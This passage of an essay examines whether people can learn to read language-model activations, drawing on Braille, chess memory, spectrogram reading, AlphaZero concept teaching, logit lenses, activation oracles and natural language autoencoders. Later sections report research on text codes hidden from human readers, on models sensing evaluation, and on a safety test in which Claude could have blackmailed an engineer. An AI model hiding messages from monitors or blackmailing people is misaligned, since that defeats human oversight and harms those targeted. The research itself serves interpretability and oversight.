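Braille shows that people can take in language through the fingertips. Each cell has six positions for a raised dot, which gives 64 patterns, or 6 bits if all were equally likely. Text is much more predictable than that, so each cell carries far less than 6 bits, and a Braille reader would have to reach 120 words a minute to match a fast typist's information rate. Braille readers are generally slower than people reading print. Braille also takes long practice, and it only conveys words that somebody has already written.

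Other devices send pictures or signals to the skin. Port and colleagues mention BrainPort, a commercial device that turns images into patterns on a 20-by-20 grid of electrodes resting on the tongue. Each pattern could in theory carry at least 400 bits, but only if the user could feel every electrode separately. In *Using Space and Time to Encode Vibrotactile Information* (2015), Scott Novich and David Eagleman found that people identified patterns from vibrating motors on their lower backs better when the vibration swept from motor to motor than when several motors vibrated together. Designers therefore can't assume that each motor adds its own information.

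*Sensing the Shape of Data* (2025) compared touch and sound directly. Blind and low-vision learners answered questions about the shape of histograms using two tactile displays and a sonification. They completed 18 of 21 tasks correctly with the better tactile display and 14 of 21 with sound, but the difference between the three formats was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that touch is more accurate. The learners were significantly more confident with the other tactile display than with sound. For people who can't use a graph, either sense provides information they would otherwise miss, which is a good reason to develop these tools whatever their value for reading networks.

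### A new channel or another entrance?

The rates for single tasks suggest that switching from sight to sound or touch doesn't help much. Estimates for speech and reading are similar, and the measured rates for touch are lower. But this compares the senses one at a time, and someone who used two at once might still take in more.

Experiments in which people watch or listen for targets in a rapid stream suggest that sound might carry what the eye cannot. After noticing one target, people often miss another that follows within a few hundred milliseconds. *Restricted Attentional Capacity Within but Not Between Sensory Modalities* (Duncan, Martens and Ward, 1997) found this effect when both targets were visual or both were sounds, but not when there was one of each. On this evidence, vision and hearing have at least partly separate attention. However, *The Attentional Blink Across Stimulus Modalities*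 (Arnell and Jolicœur, 1999) did find the effect across the two senses and attributed it to a central limit, so whether it occurs across senses seems to depend on the task.

In *A Central Capacity Limit to the Simultaneous Storage of Visual and Auditory Arrays in Working Memory* (2007), Saults and Cowan showed people coloured squares while several loudspeakers played spoken digits. People had to remember the squares, the digits, or both. At first, remembering the squares as well did little harm to memory for the digits. The researchers then added more sights and sounds after each display to erase any lingering sensory impression. After that, people remembered no more items in total from both senses than from vision alone, which was three or four.

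Fougnie and Marois disputed the interpretation in *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (2011). Suppose someone remembers four squares or one digit when tested on each alone, and three squares and one digit when tested on both. The unchanged total of four suggests one shared store, but losing only a quarter of the squares and none of the digits looks more like two stores that interfere slightly. When they allowed for such differences in capacity, they found evidence for separate stores as well as a shared limit.

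In the study by Hills and colleagues, only 9 of 55 people who had both notes and bars said they relied on both equally for their first guess. Of the 19 musicians who answered, 18 relied on the notes, and one participant who found the bars a hindrance closed their eyes. Musicians also reported more mental effort with both than with sound alone. This doesn't prove that they couldn't have used both, because the bars and notes carried the same information and the musicians had little reason to use both. A harder test would give people different information through each sense and ask a question that needs both.

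That harder case matters most for someone reading a model, because even if a second sense lets them hold another item or two, they still have to combine what they heard with what they saw. If two variables of a five-way interaction are turned into sounds, the reader still has to relate all five, and these experiments give no evidence that people can relate more variables when some are heard and others seen.

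Monitoring by ear is less demanding, since the listener only has to notice a change and then look at the screen. But if researchers know which change to worry about, a program can check for it continuously and sound an alarm. Listening continuously helps only when they can't say in advance what a problem would look like, and only if they would recognise one by ear. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can do this with a neural network.

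## Can people learn to read more?

Most of the people who tested these displays had practised for a few hours at most. That may make the displays look worse than they are, since typing and reading take years to learn. People who practised for weeks in a four-dimensional maze got better at finding their way, and experts in some fields seem to take in far more at a glance than working memory should allow.

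### How chess masters remember a board

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, then asked each to set it up from memory on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

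Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as one chunk, so their advantage doesn't simply come from a larger memory. Someone who can hold only about five chunks in mind could remember 20 or more pieces if each chunk had four or five pieces. On this account, the player keeps only a label for each chunk in working memory and uses it to retrieve the details from long-term memory. Chunks may also help players decide where to look. Adriaan de Groot had earlier found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, but spent less time on bad ones.

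The random-board test used one player at each level and only a few positions, so it could easily have missed a small difference. A later review by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, summarised in Mind Hacks' *Expertise vs Randomness* (2007), found that strong players generally keep some advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one than on real positions. This fits the theory of chunks. *Memory for the Meaningless* points out that even scrambled material contains a few small meaningful patterns by chance. A master who could recognise only whole positions would have no advantage on random boards.

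### From 7 digits to 80

Chess masters may have unusual abilities to begin with. To avoid this problem, Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, trained SF, an undergraduate with an average memory. They read out random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. Over 25 months and more than 250 hours of practice, the number of digits he could repeat rose from 7 to about 80.

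On the fourth day, SF explained at length that he had reached his limit. On the fifth, he began to treat groups of digits as running times. SF was a good long-distance runner, so he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added rules for groups that couldn't be times, such as 896, which he remembered as the age of a very old man, 89.6 years. After six months, he was coding 95% of the digits in ways like these. He also developed a way to retrieve the groups in order, and by the end he could recall over 90% of the digits from a whole session, which shows that he was storing them in long-term memory.

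Ericsson et al. concluded from SF's progress that there is "seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice", but that is true only in a narrow sense. SF could still repeat only about seven random consonants, because he memorized digits as running times and couldn't do the same with letters. His success also doesn't show that practice can increase throughput, since he heard 80 digits, or about 266 bits, over 80 seconds, a rate of 3.3 bits per second. He also didn't have to relate the digits to each other, so his skill wouldn't have helped with a five-way interaction.

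### Patterns that recur and answers that arrive

Chunks form when the same patterns keep coming back and people find out whether they have read them correctly. Kahneman and Klein similarly argue in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the quality of expert intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. SF had both advantages, because he already knew his running times and found out after every list whether he had got it right.

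Activations meet the first condition better than you might expect. The order of the 8,192 numbers is arbitrary, but it is the same for every input to a given model. An activation drawn as a grid of coloured squares would look random to a beginner, but the same patterns would recur whenever the model processed similar text. With enough examples, a reader might learn to recognise some of them.

Whether readers can get reliable feedback depends on the question. A program could show someone an activation, ask what the text was about and then reveal the answer, hundreds of times a day. It could do the same for deception only if somebody already knew whether the model was being deceptive. People could practise on models with faults that researchers had planted, but they might learn to recognise only those kinds of fault.

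### Reading speech from a picture

The closest precedent for reading activations this way is reading spectrograms. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time along the bottom, frequency up the side and darker shades where there is more energy. The spectrograms in Lamel's *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (1988) showed 128 frequencies every millisecond, or 128,000 numbers per second of speech.

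Most researchers used to think that spectrograms were extremely difficult to read, because each speech sound looks different depending on its neighbours. In a 1973 experiment, two researchers fully identified only 33% of the sounds in 19 sentences, although they could see only 300 milliseconds at a time. Then Victor Zue, a speech researcher, spent at least 2,000 hours learning to read them. (Lamel also gives a figure of 2,500 to 3,000 hours.)

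In experiments published in 1980, Zue labelled the sounds in 23 sentences without knowing what the speaker had said. He could give up to three labels for each sound, and more than 85% of the time, one of them matched the transcription of at least one of three trained phoneticians. The phoneticians agreed with each other about 85% of the time, but they didn't get three attempts at each sound, so the comparison doesn't show that Zue was as accurate as they were. Still, his results show that the pictures contained most of the information and that a person could learn to extract it.

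Lamel explains the process with a spectrogram of a single unknown word. A hiss with most of its energy above 4,000 hertz is probably an "s" or a "z". Two dark bands that come together at the end of a vowel suggest a "k" or "g" follows. Such clues leave several possibilities for many of the sounds, but in a dictionary of 20,000 words, only "consequence" fitted all the clues. Picking one word out of 20,000 takes about 14 bits, even though the spectrogram contained roughly 100,000 numbers. Zue's skill is therefore compatible with a throughput of about 10 bits per second.

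Beginners made useful progress in much less time. After 10 hours of training, a group of five students got 51% of the sounds right with their first choice and 83% within their first three. Stephanie Seneff, who had 30 to 40 hours of experience, improved from 60% to 69% over 49 sentences.

These skills didn't transfer perfectly to new voices. In a 1984 study, eight people spent 22 hours learning to recognise 50 words from spectrograms. They identified 95% of the spectrograms they had trained on and 91% of new recordings by the same speaker, but only 76% when the speaker was new. Lamel tested five experienced readers on consonants such as "p" and "b" from 299 speakers, showing them only each consonant and its neighbouring sounds so that they couldn't guess the word. Their first choice was right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. On average, they scored about 10 percentage points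 lower than people who listened to the same sounds.

Lamel also tried to write down the readers' knowledge as rules for a computer program, which was much harder than expected. Readers seemed to notice more than they could express, even when asked to explain their reasoning. This could be a problem for oversight, because an expert who had learned to read activations might correctly sense that something was wrong but be unable to give reasons others could check. Other people would have to rely on the expert's record on test cases.

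Spectrograms are also easier to learn to read than activations. Their axes have a physical meaning, and English has only about 40 basic speech sounds. Zue already spoke English, so he was learning a new way to see familiar things, whereas some of what a language model represents may not be familiar to anyone.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people concepts they didn't already have. AlphaZero, a chess program made by Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. It combines a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that explores how the game might continue.

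Like features in a language model, the concepts are directions in activation space. To find them, Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Any concept that explained the difference was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search ranked highest and compared it with lines that the search had considered and ranked lower. They then looked for a list of numbers v such that

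v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation t steps into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a worse line, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. In other words, the concept should be more strongly present when AlphaZero follows its plan than when it doesn't. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which makes most of them zero. (A list containing only zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so the method also needs some way to rule that out.)

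This produced many candidate concepts, some of which were already known to chess players or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether each concept was teachable. They found other positions that fitted the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This check removed 97.6% of the candidates.

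To check that a concept was new, they tried to reconstruct v from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, once using directions from AlphaZero's own games and once using directions from grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both filters. The check is indirect, however, because a plan could be rare in grandmasters' games even if they know it, simply because they dislike it.

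The human students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last test at random and never told the grandmasters what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

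| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before study and 47% afterwards. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Any results that fit those totals would have a standard error of at least 0.3, calculated across concepts in the usual way. The average gain could still be significant, but less clearly so. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

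The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because seeing AlphaZero's solutions encouraged them to look for strange, quiet moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, which is the comparison they made for the student network.

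It is also hard to tell whether the grandmasters lacked a concept or missed a move. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later, because the pawn move has weakened the black king. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses, so the one who missed this idea may not have calculated far enough ahead.

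The study is therefore reasonable evidence that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves by studying a dozen or so examples, but weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters also never looked at the network's activations. The researchers used a computer to analyze the network and choose positions that illustrated the concepts, so the grandmasters only had to study chess positions, which they were already very good at.

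### New words and a model as teacher

Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly because the concepts were hard to put into words. A description in ordinary language makes a new concept sound like the old ones it resembles. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for precise human concepts that people want to teach machines. A new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

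They demonstrate one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both examples show that a new word can help people control a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the examples don't show that a word can help someone grasp an unfamiliar machine concept.

A new word can slow people down until they have learned what it stands for, as the named concepts did in the experiment with rules about aliens. The number of words needed is also a problem. By a common estimate, chess masters learn about 50,000 chunks over years of play. Learning 50,000 new words for features would cover about 0.15% of the 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary. New words would therefore make most sense for a few concepts that come up often or matter a great deal.

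*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes agentic interpretability, in which a language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over a conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, either implicitly, from earlier parts of the conversation, or explicitly, for example in a graph of the person's knowledge. The person in turn builds a better picture of how the model works.

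A tutor that knows what you have misunderstood can choose the next example accordingly, which could speed up learning. The grandmasters had no such help. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds.

The drawback is that the student depends on the system they are supposed to be checking. A model that tracks what the student doesn't know also has the information it would need to mislead them, and even an honest model could describe its own workings wrongly. To guard against both problems, students could test themselves by predicting what the model will do on new inputs, as long as someone other than the model chooses the inputs and marks the answers.

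### Would the skill expire?

Developers keep replacing language models, whereas the rules of chess stay the same for a player's whole career. Retraining a network from a different random starting point can change what each number in its activations represents, so a reader who had learned to recognise patterns in the raw numbers would have to start again. Zue's 2,000 hours of practice amount to 50 weeks of full-time work, and a model might be out of use by the time somebody had learned to read it that well.

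Features may carry over from one model to the next better than raw numbers do. Bricken and colleagues compared two small language models with different random starting points and found that sparse autoencoders gave mostly similar features for both. But this was an easy case, because both models had a single layer and the same design and training data, whereas successive commercial models differ in size, design and data.

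Chess programs provide more indirect evidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. If people and a self-taught program independently arrive at the same concepts, two language models trained on similar text might well do so too. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a limit to this overlap in another strong chess network, where concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

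The concepts people already have, which take the least effort to learn, may therefore be the most likely to recur. Training would help people most with unfamiliar concepts, but those could also be the first to change. Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in positions where two versions of the same program disagreed.

Some of what people learn from a model would stay useful after the model is replaced. A good chess plan that a grandmaster learns from AlphaZero is still good after AlphaZero is gone, because its quality depends on the game. Knowing how a particular network represents that plan is useful only while that network, or a successor that represents the plan similarly, is in use. Software could ease the switch to a new model by matching its features to the old ones and drawing them in the same places on the screen. Readers would probably still lose some accuracy, as the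 spectrogram readers did when the speaker changed.

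## How much of a model's internal state survives in a short description?

Researchers can have software turn activations into text, which people already read well, instead of teaching people to read activations. Only the software would then need retraining for each new model. But a short text is much smaller than the activation it describes. One activation of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up 131,072 bits, whereas 100 words of English carry about 500. How useful the text is depends on which information it keeps and whether its sentences are true.

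### The nearest words

The cheapest translation is a list of words. A model normally compares only its final activation with the fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, makes the same comparison at an earlier layer. As *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, this shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, give the formula as

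softmax(W × norm(h)),

where h is the activation, norm rescales it as the model does before its output, W contains the direction for each token, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

Fan and colleagues tried the lens on a model that takes audio input. In their clearest case, they played a clip and asked which president had to resign. The model's transcription of the clip was garbled, but "water" and "gate" ranked first at neighbouring points in the audio, and "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" ranked first at other points. "Nixon" was one of the answer choices given with the question, but the model processes the audio before the question, so it can't have copied the name from the choices. Other readouts were patchier. The relevant concept appeared at only 4–30% of the points in a clip, and a randomly chosen point often gave noise. More than a third of the top-ranked words were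 Chinese, although the clips and questions were in English.

The logit lens works poorly in early layers because it assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change to an activation would change the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging the result over many positions in 1,000 texts gives one matrix J for each layer, and the formula becomes

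softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

The averaging picks out what an activation generally inclines the model to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one text. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" in some middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number was in the sentence.

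The lens captures only a small part of an activation, but that part has a large effect on what the model says. About 25 of the lens's word directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the activation's variance. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each item in a category, such as a sport, into a part the lens can read, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item in the category and name it. When they swapped in the readable part of a different item, that item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping in the remainder, scaled to the same size, had this result in only 5% of trials, which suggests that variance is a poor guide to how much a part of an activation affects the model's answer.

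A list of words also loses the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how the model has connected the three. The lens can show a concept as a single item only if it has its own token, so "prompt injection" (malicious instructions hidden in a text) appears as two separate words. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes how this limit depends on the model's vocabulary. Some tokens in Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model, are whole Chinese phrases, and the lens listed ones meaning "what does it mean" when the model processed ambiguous sentences. English vocabularies rarely have such tokens, so the lens might miss the same state in a model trained mainly on English.

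The review recommends the Jacobian lens for suggesting hypotheses and, less confidently, for testing them. A commenter on the review tried a released lens as a detector for a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based on word counts, but the lead was too small to meet the standard the commenter had set in advance. The lens is also still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report better readouts from a version that groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give noise.

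### Labels written by machines

Sparse autoencoder features capture more of an activation than the lenses do, but they have no labels. Usually a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label. To check the label, a model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other texts, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. In 2023, a group at OpenAI automated this procedure for the neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. A label can score well by naming something that merely tends to accompany what the feature responds to, and then fail on different texts. The OpenAI group acknowledged this weakness, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) also point it out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

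Researchers had run into this problem before machines wrote the labels. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, another older language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one collection of texts often had an obvious common theme, but in a different collection the same neuron's top sentences could have a different theme that was just as obvious. Either theme would have made a convincing label. This happens partly because any one collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. A machine that reads top examples from a single collection can produce the same kind of misleading label for millions of features.

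Labels also discard information that the autoencoder had kept. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but that figure depends on each feature's exact direction and strength, which aren't in its label. Nobody knows how much of the activation you could recover from the labels alone. If an activation has 300 active features and each label is ten words long, the labels total 3,000 words and take about twelve minutes to read.

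### Asking an activation a question

A person with one specific question about a model's internal state doesn't need a full list of what it contains. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of a model to take an activation as part of its input and answer questions about it. Training on about a million examples took only 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines conversations about activations, yes/no classification tasks, and predicting the words that came before or after an activation.

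An oracle's description of a model's internal state can be as short as one bit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed for real work. The researchers presented the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the one it read last.

However, oracles make things up, and their answers can be vague. *Building Better Activation Oracles* adds that it is hard to tell whether an oracle has found anything beyond the text, because it might reconstruct the surrounding words from the activation and answer from those. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When they asked about a model's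 answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They argue that such errors are hard to spot because the oracle can build a plausible story from the question.

An oracle also helps only people who know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Their own method, which needs no question, suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a Russian speaker. Someone using an oracle would have found it hard to think of asking about that.

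### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

That method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models that train together. The describer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have contained information about the original.

Both start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description and converts its own last activation into a guess at the original one. If h is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, and ĥ is the guess, the loss is

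L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Variance explained compares this with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

At first, the describer writes nonsense, because the model it is copied from has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The describer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This typically brought variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, the describer was learning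 to imitate guesses that Opus 4.5 had made from the text alone, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The main training uses reinforcement learning. For each activation, the describer writes several descriptions. The reconstructor guesses the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to better guesses more likely. The reconstructor also learns to make better guesses from these descriptions. The loss doesn't require readable text, so a penalty keeps the describer close to the style it learned in the warm start.

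Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models, each on a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Using descriptions of under 500 tokens, the NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in that layer's activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for openly available models. A separate language model, given only the descriptions and ten possible continuations of each text, picked the real continuation at least 96% of the time.

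Some descriptions contain information that the model can't easily report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age of bloggers, and the period in which books were written. It guessed better on all three tasks from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read the text and was more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source, so such descriptions may add less when a capable model can study the transcript.

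### How 2,000 bits can stand in for 7,100

If activations had no structure, these results would be impossible. Suppose that the 8,192 numbers in a Llama activation were independent and each followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution. To explain 0.7 of the variance, a description would have to reduce the average squared error to 0.3 of its starting value. Information theory puts the minimum cost at ½ log₂(1/0.3), or about 0.87 bits, for each number. For the whole activation, that makes

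8,192 × 0.87 ≈ 7,100 bits.

500 tokens of English carry about 2,000 bits, at 3.94 characters per token and 1 bit per character. If activations had no structure, 2,000 bits could explain less than 30% of their variance.

Real activations take fewer bits to describe because their numbers are related. Suppose that 80% of the variance lay in 200 equally strong directions. A description could explain seven-eighths of that, or 70% of the total, with 300 bits, at 1.5 bits per direction. Nobody has shown that activations are quite this simple, and in Llama-3.1-8B the residual stream used most of its available dimensions. But activations could also lie on a curved surface. A few facts about the text might then be enough to locate an activation, even if the variance were spread over many directions.

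The description doesn't have to specify all of this structure, because much of it is already in the reconstructor's weights. A description of a rhyming couplet about a carrot makes the reconstructor compute much of what the original model computed when it processed such a couplet. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. Those tokens amount to fewer than 50 characters, or about 50 bits, yet the reconstructor explained 0.64 of the variance in one layer of Qwen3-8B.

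This result makes a figure like 0.7 less impressive. Someone with the transcript can already read the last 12 tokens, and learns nothing about the model's internals from them. A person reading an NLA's description also has no reconstructor, so they get only the 2,000 bits of text, not 70% of the activation. The reconstructor can expand the description into more detail, much as a chess master can recall a whole group of pieces from the label of a familiar chunk.

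### Could the text contain a hidden code?

The 2,000-bit figure applies to ordinary prose. If a describer could choose freely from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, 500 tokens could carry about 8,300 bits, more than enough for even the unstructured activation. The describer and reconstructor could then score well with text that a human would read differently from how the reconstructor decodes it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while variance explained kept rising.

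To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change should keep the meaning but destroy any code that depends on exact wording. Variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite descriptions from a released NLA. Rewriting shifted the rebuilt activation by only 2.1% of its distance to one rebuilt from a different activation's description.

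Codes do appear in a more artificial setting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on texts made by filling in a template, so that every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A second reconstructor, trained separately, made much less use of that wording, so its use as a code was specific to the original pair. The large NLAs tested so far seem free of such codes, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect enough further training to produce them eventually.

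Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training, which did not surprise them because nothing rewards good prose. In the released NLAs, Lek and colleagues counted about two defects per description, such as unfinished sentences, repetition, or contradictory statements. Readers have to work harder to extract the meaning and may struggle to tell a garbled but true statement from a false one.

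### True themes and invented details

Many of the sentences are also false. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, a text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that a real name was coming up, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names. In the four released NLAs, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. That range may somewhat overstate the errors, since a correct claim about the model's prediction of the next text might not be supported by the text before it.

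Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell which claims in a description to trust. They had a language model extract claims about the text from descriptions and check them. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred across the descriptions for a text's last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. Part of the reason may be that themes last for many tokens, so many recurring claims are probably about themes.

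Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims in the descriptions, even though deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The rate stayed roughly flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs, and it rose as reconstruction improved when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three other models. That correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims, because two things that both rise during training will be correlated whether or not one causes the other.

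When Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded true claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, but mainly because they became vague. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean, with gift cards from Cornell as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward described an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but tells the reader little. Using the same reward only briefly, at the end of training, worked better. It made the claims more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

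### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a sentence true

Training compares the reconstructed vector with the original and doesn't check whether the description's sentences are true. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction therefore tests only whether a description identifies an activation, which it can do without describing the activation correctly. Naming the Korean chronicle, for example, improves the reconstructor's guess because the text is about Korean history, and the loss includes no penalty for naming a chronicle the text never mentioned. If two kings' names lead to almost the same guess, training favors the right one only slightly, if at all.

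Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Dingeto calls that figure a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive and often missed even a topic that the activation was known to contain. Reconstruction collapsed when Dingeto hid all the content words, so it depends heavily on the overall gist of a description, even if most details don't affect it.

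Denamganaï ran a similar test with the reconstructor in place of a human reader. Unlike a person, the reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation, which gave it an advantage. It ranked an activation's own description above those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was the same description with one false claim about the conversation added, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that isn't clearly better than guessing. The study assumed the NLA's own description was true, so it may underestimate how well the reconstructor can identify an error-free description.

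All these errors concern the text, so anyone can check them. Overseers are more interested in what the model believes or intends, and claims about that usually have nothing to be checked against. Anthropic acknowledges that the same kind of error could affect these claims. In one safety test, where Claude could have blackmailed an engineer, an NLA description contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether the model believed this, so they checked whether such phrases appeared more often when you would expect them to. The phrases appeared more often in tests than in real use, and making the tests more realistic tended to make them rarer. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would give the same results. The experiments are good evidence that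 the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but they can't show that this difference is a belief.

Editing a description is a more direct check. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line mentioned a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows the edited content can influence what the model writes, but it doesn't test the description's other claims.

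### What the missing variance may contain

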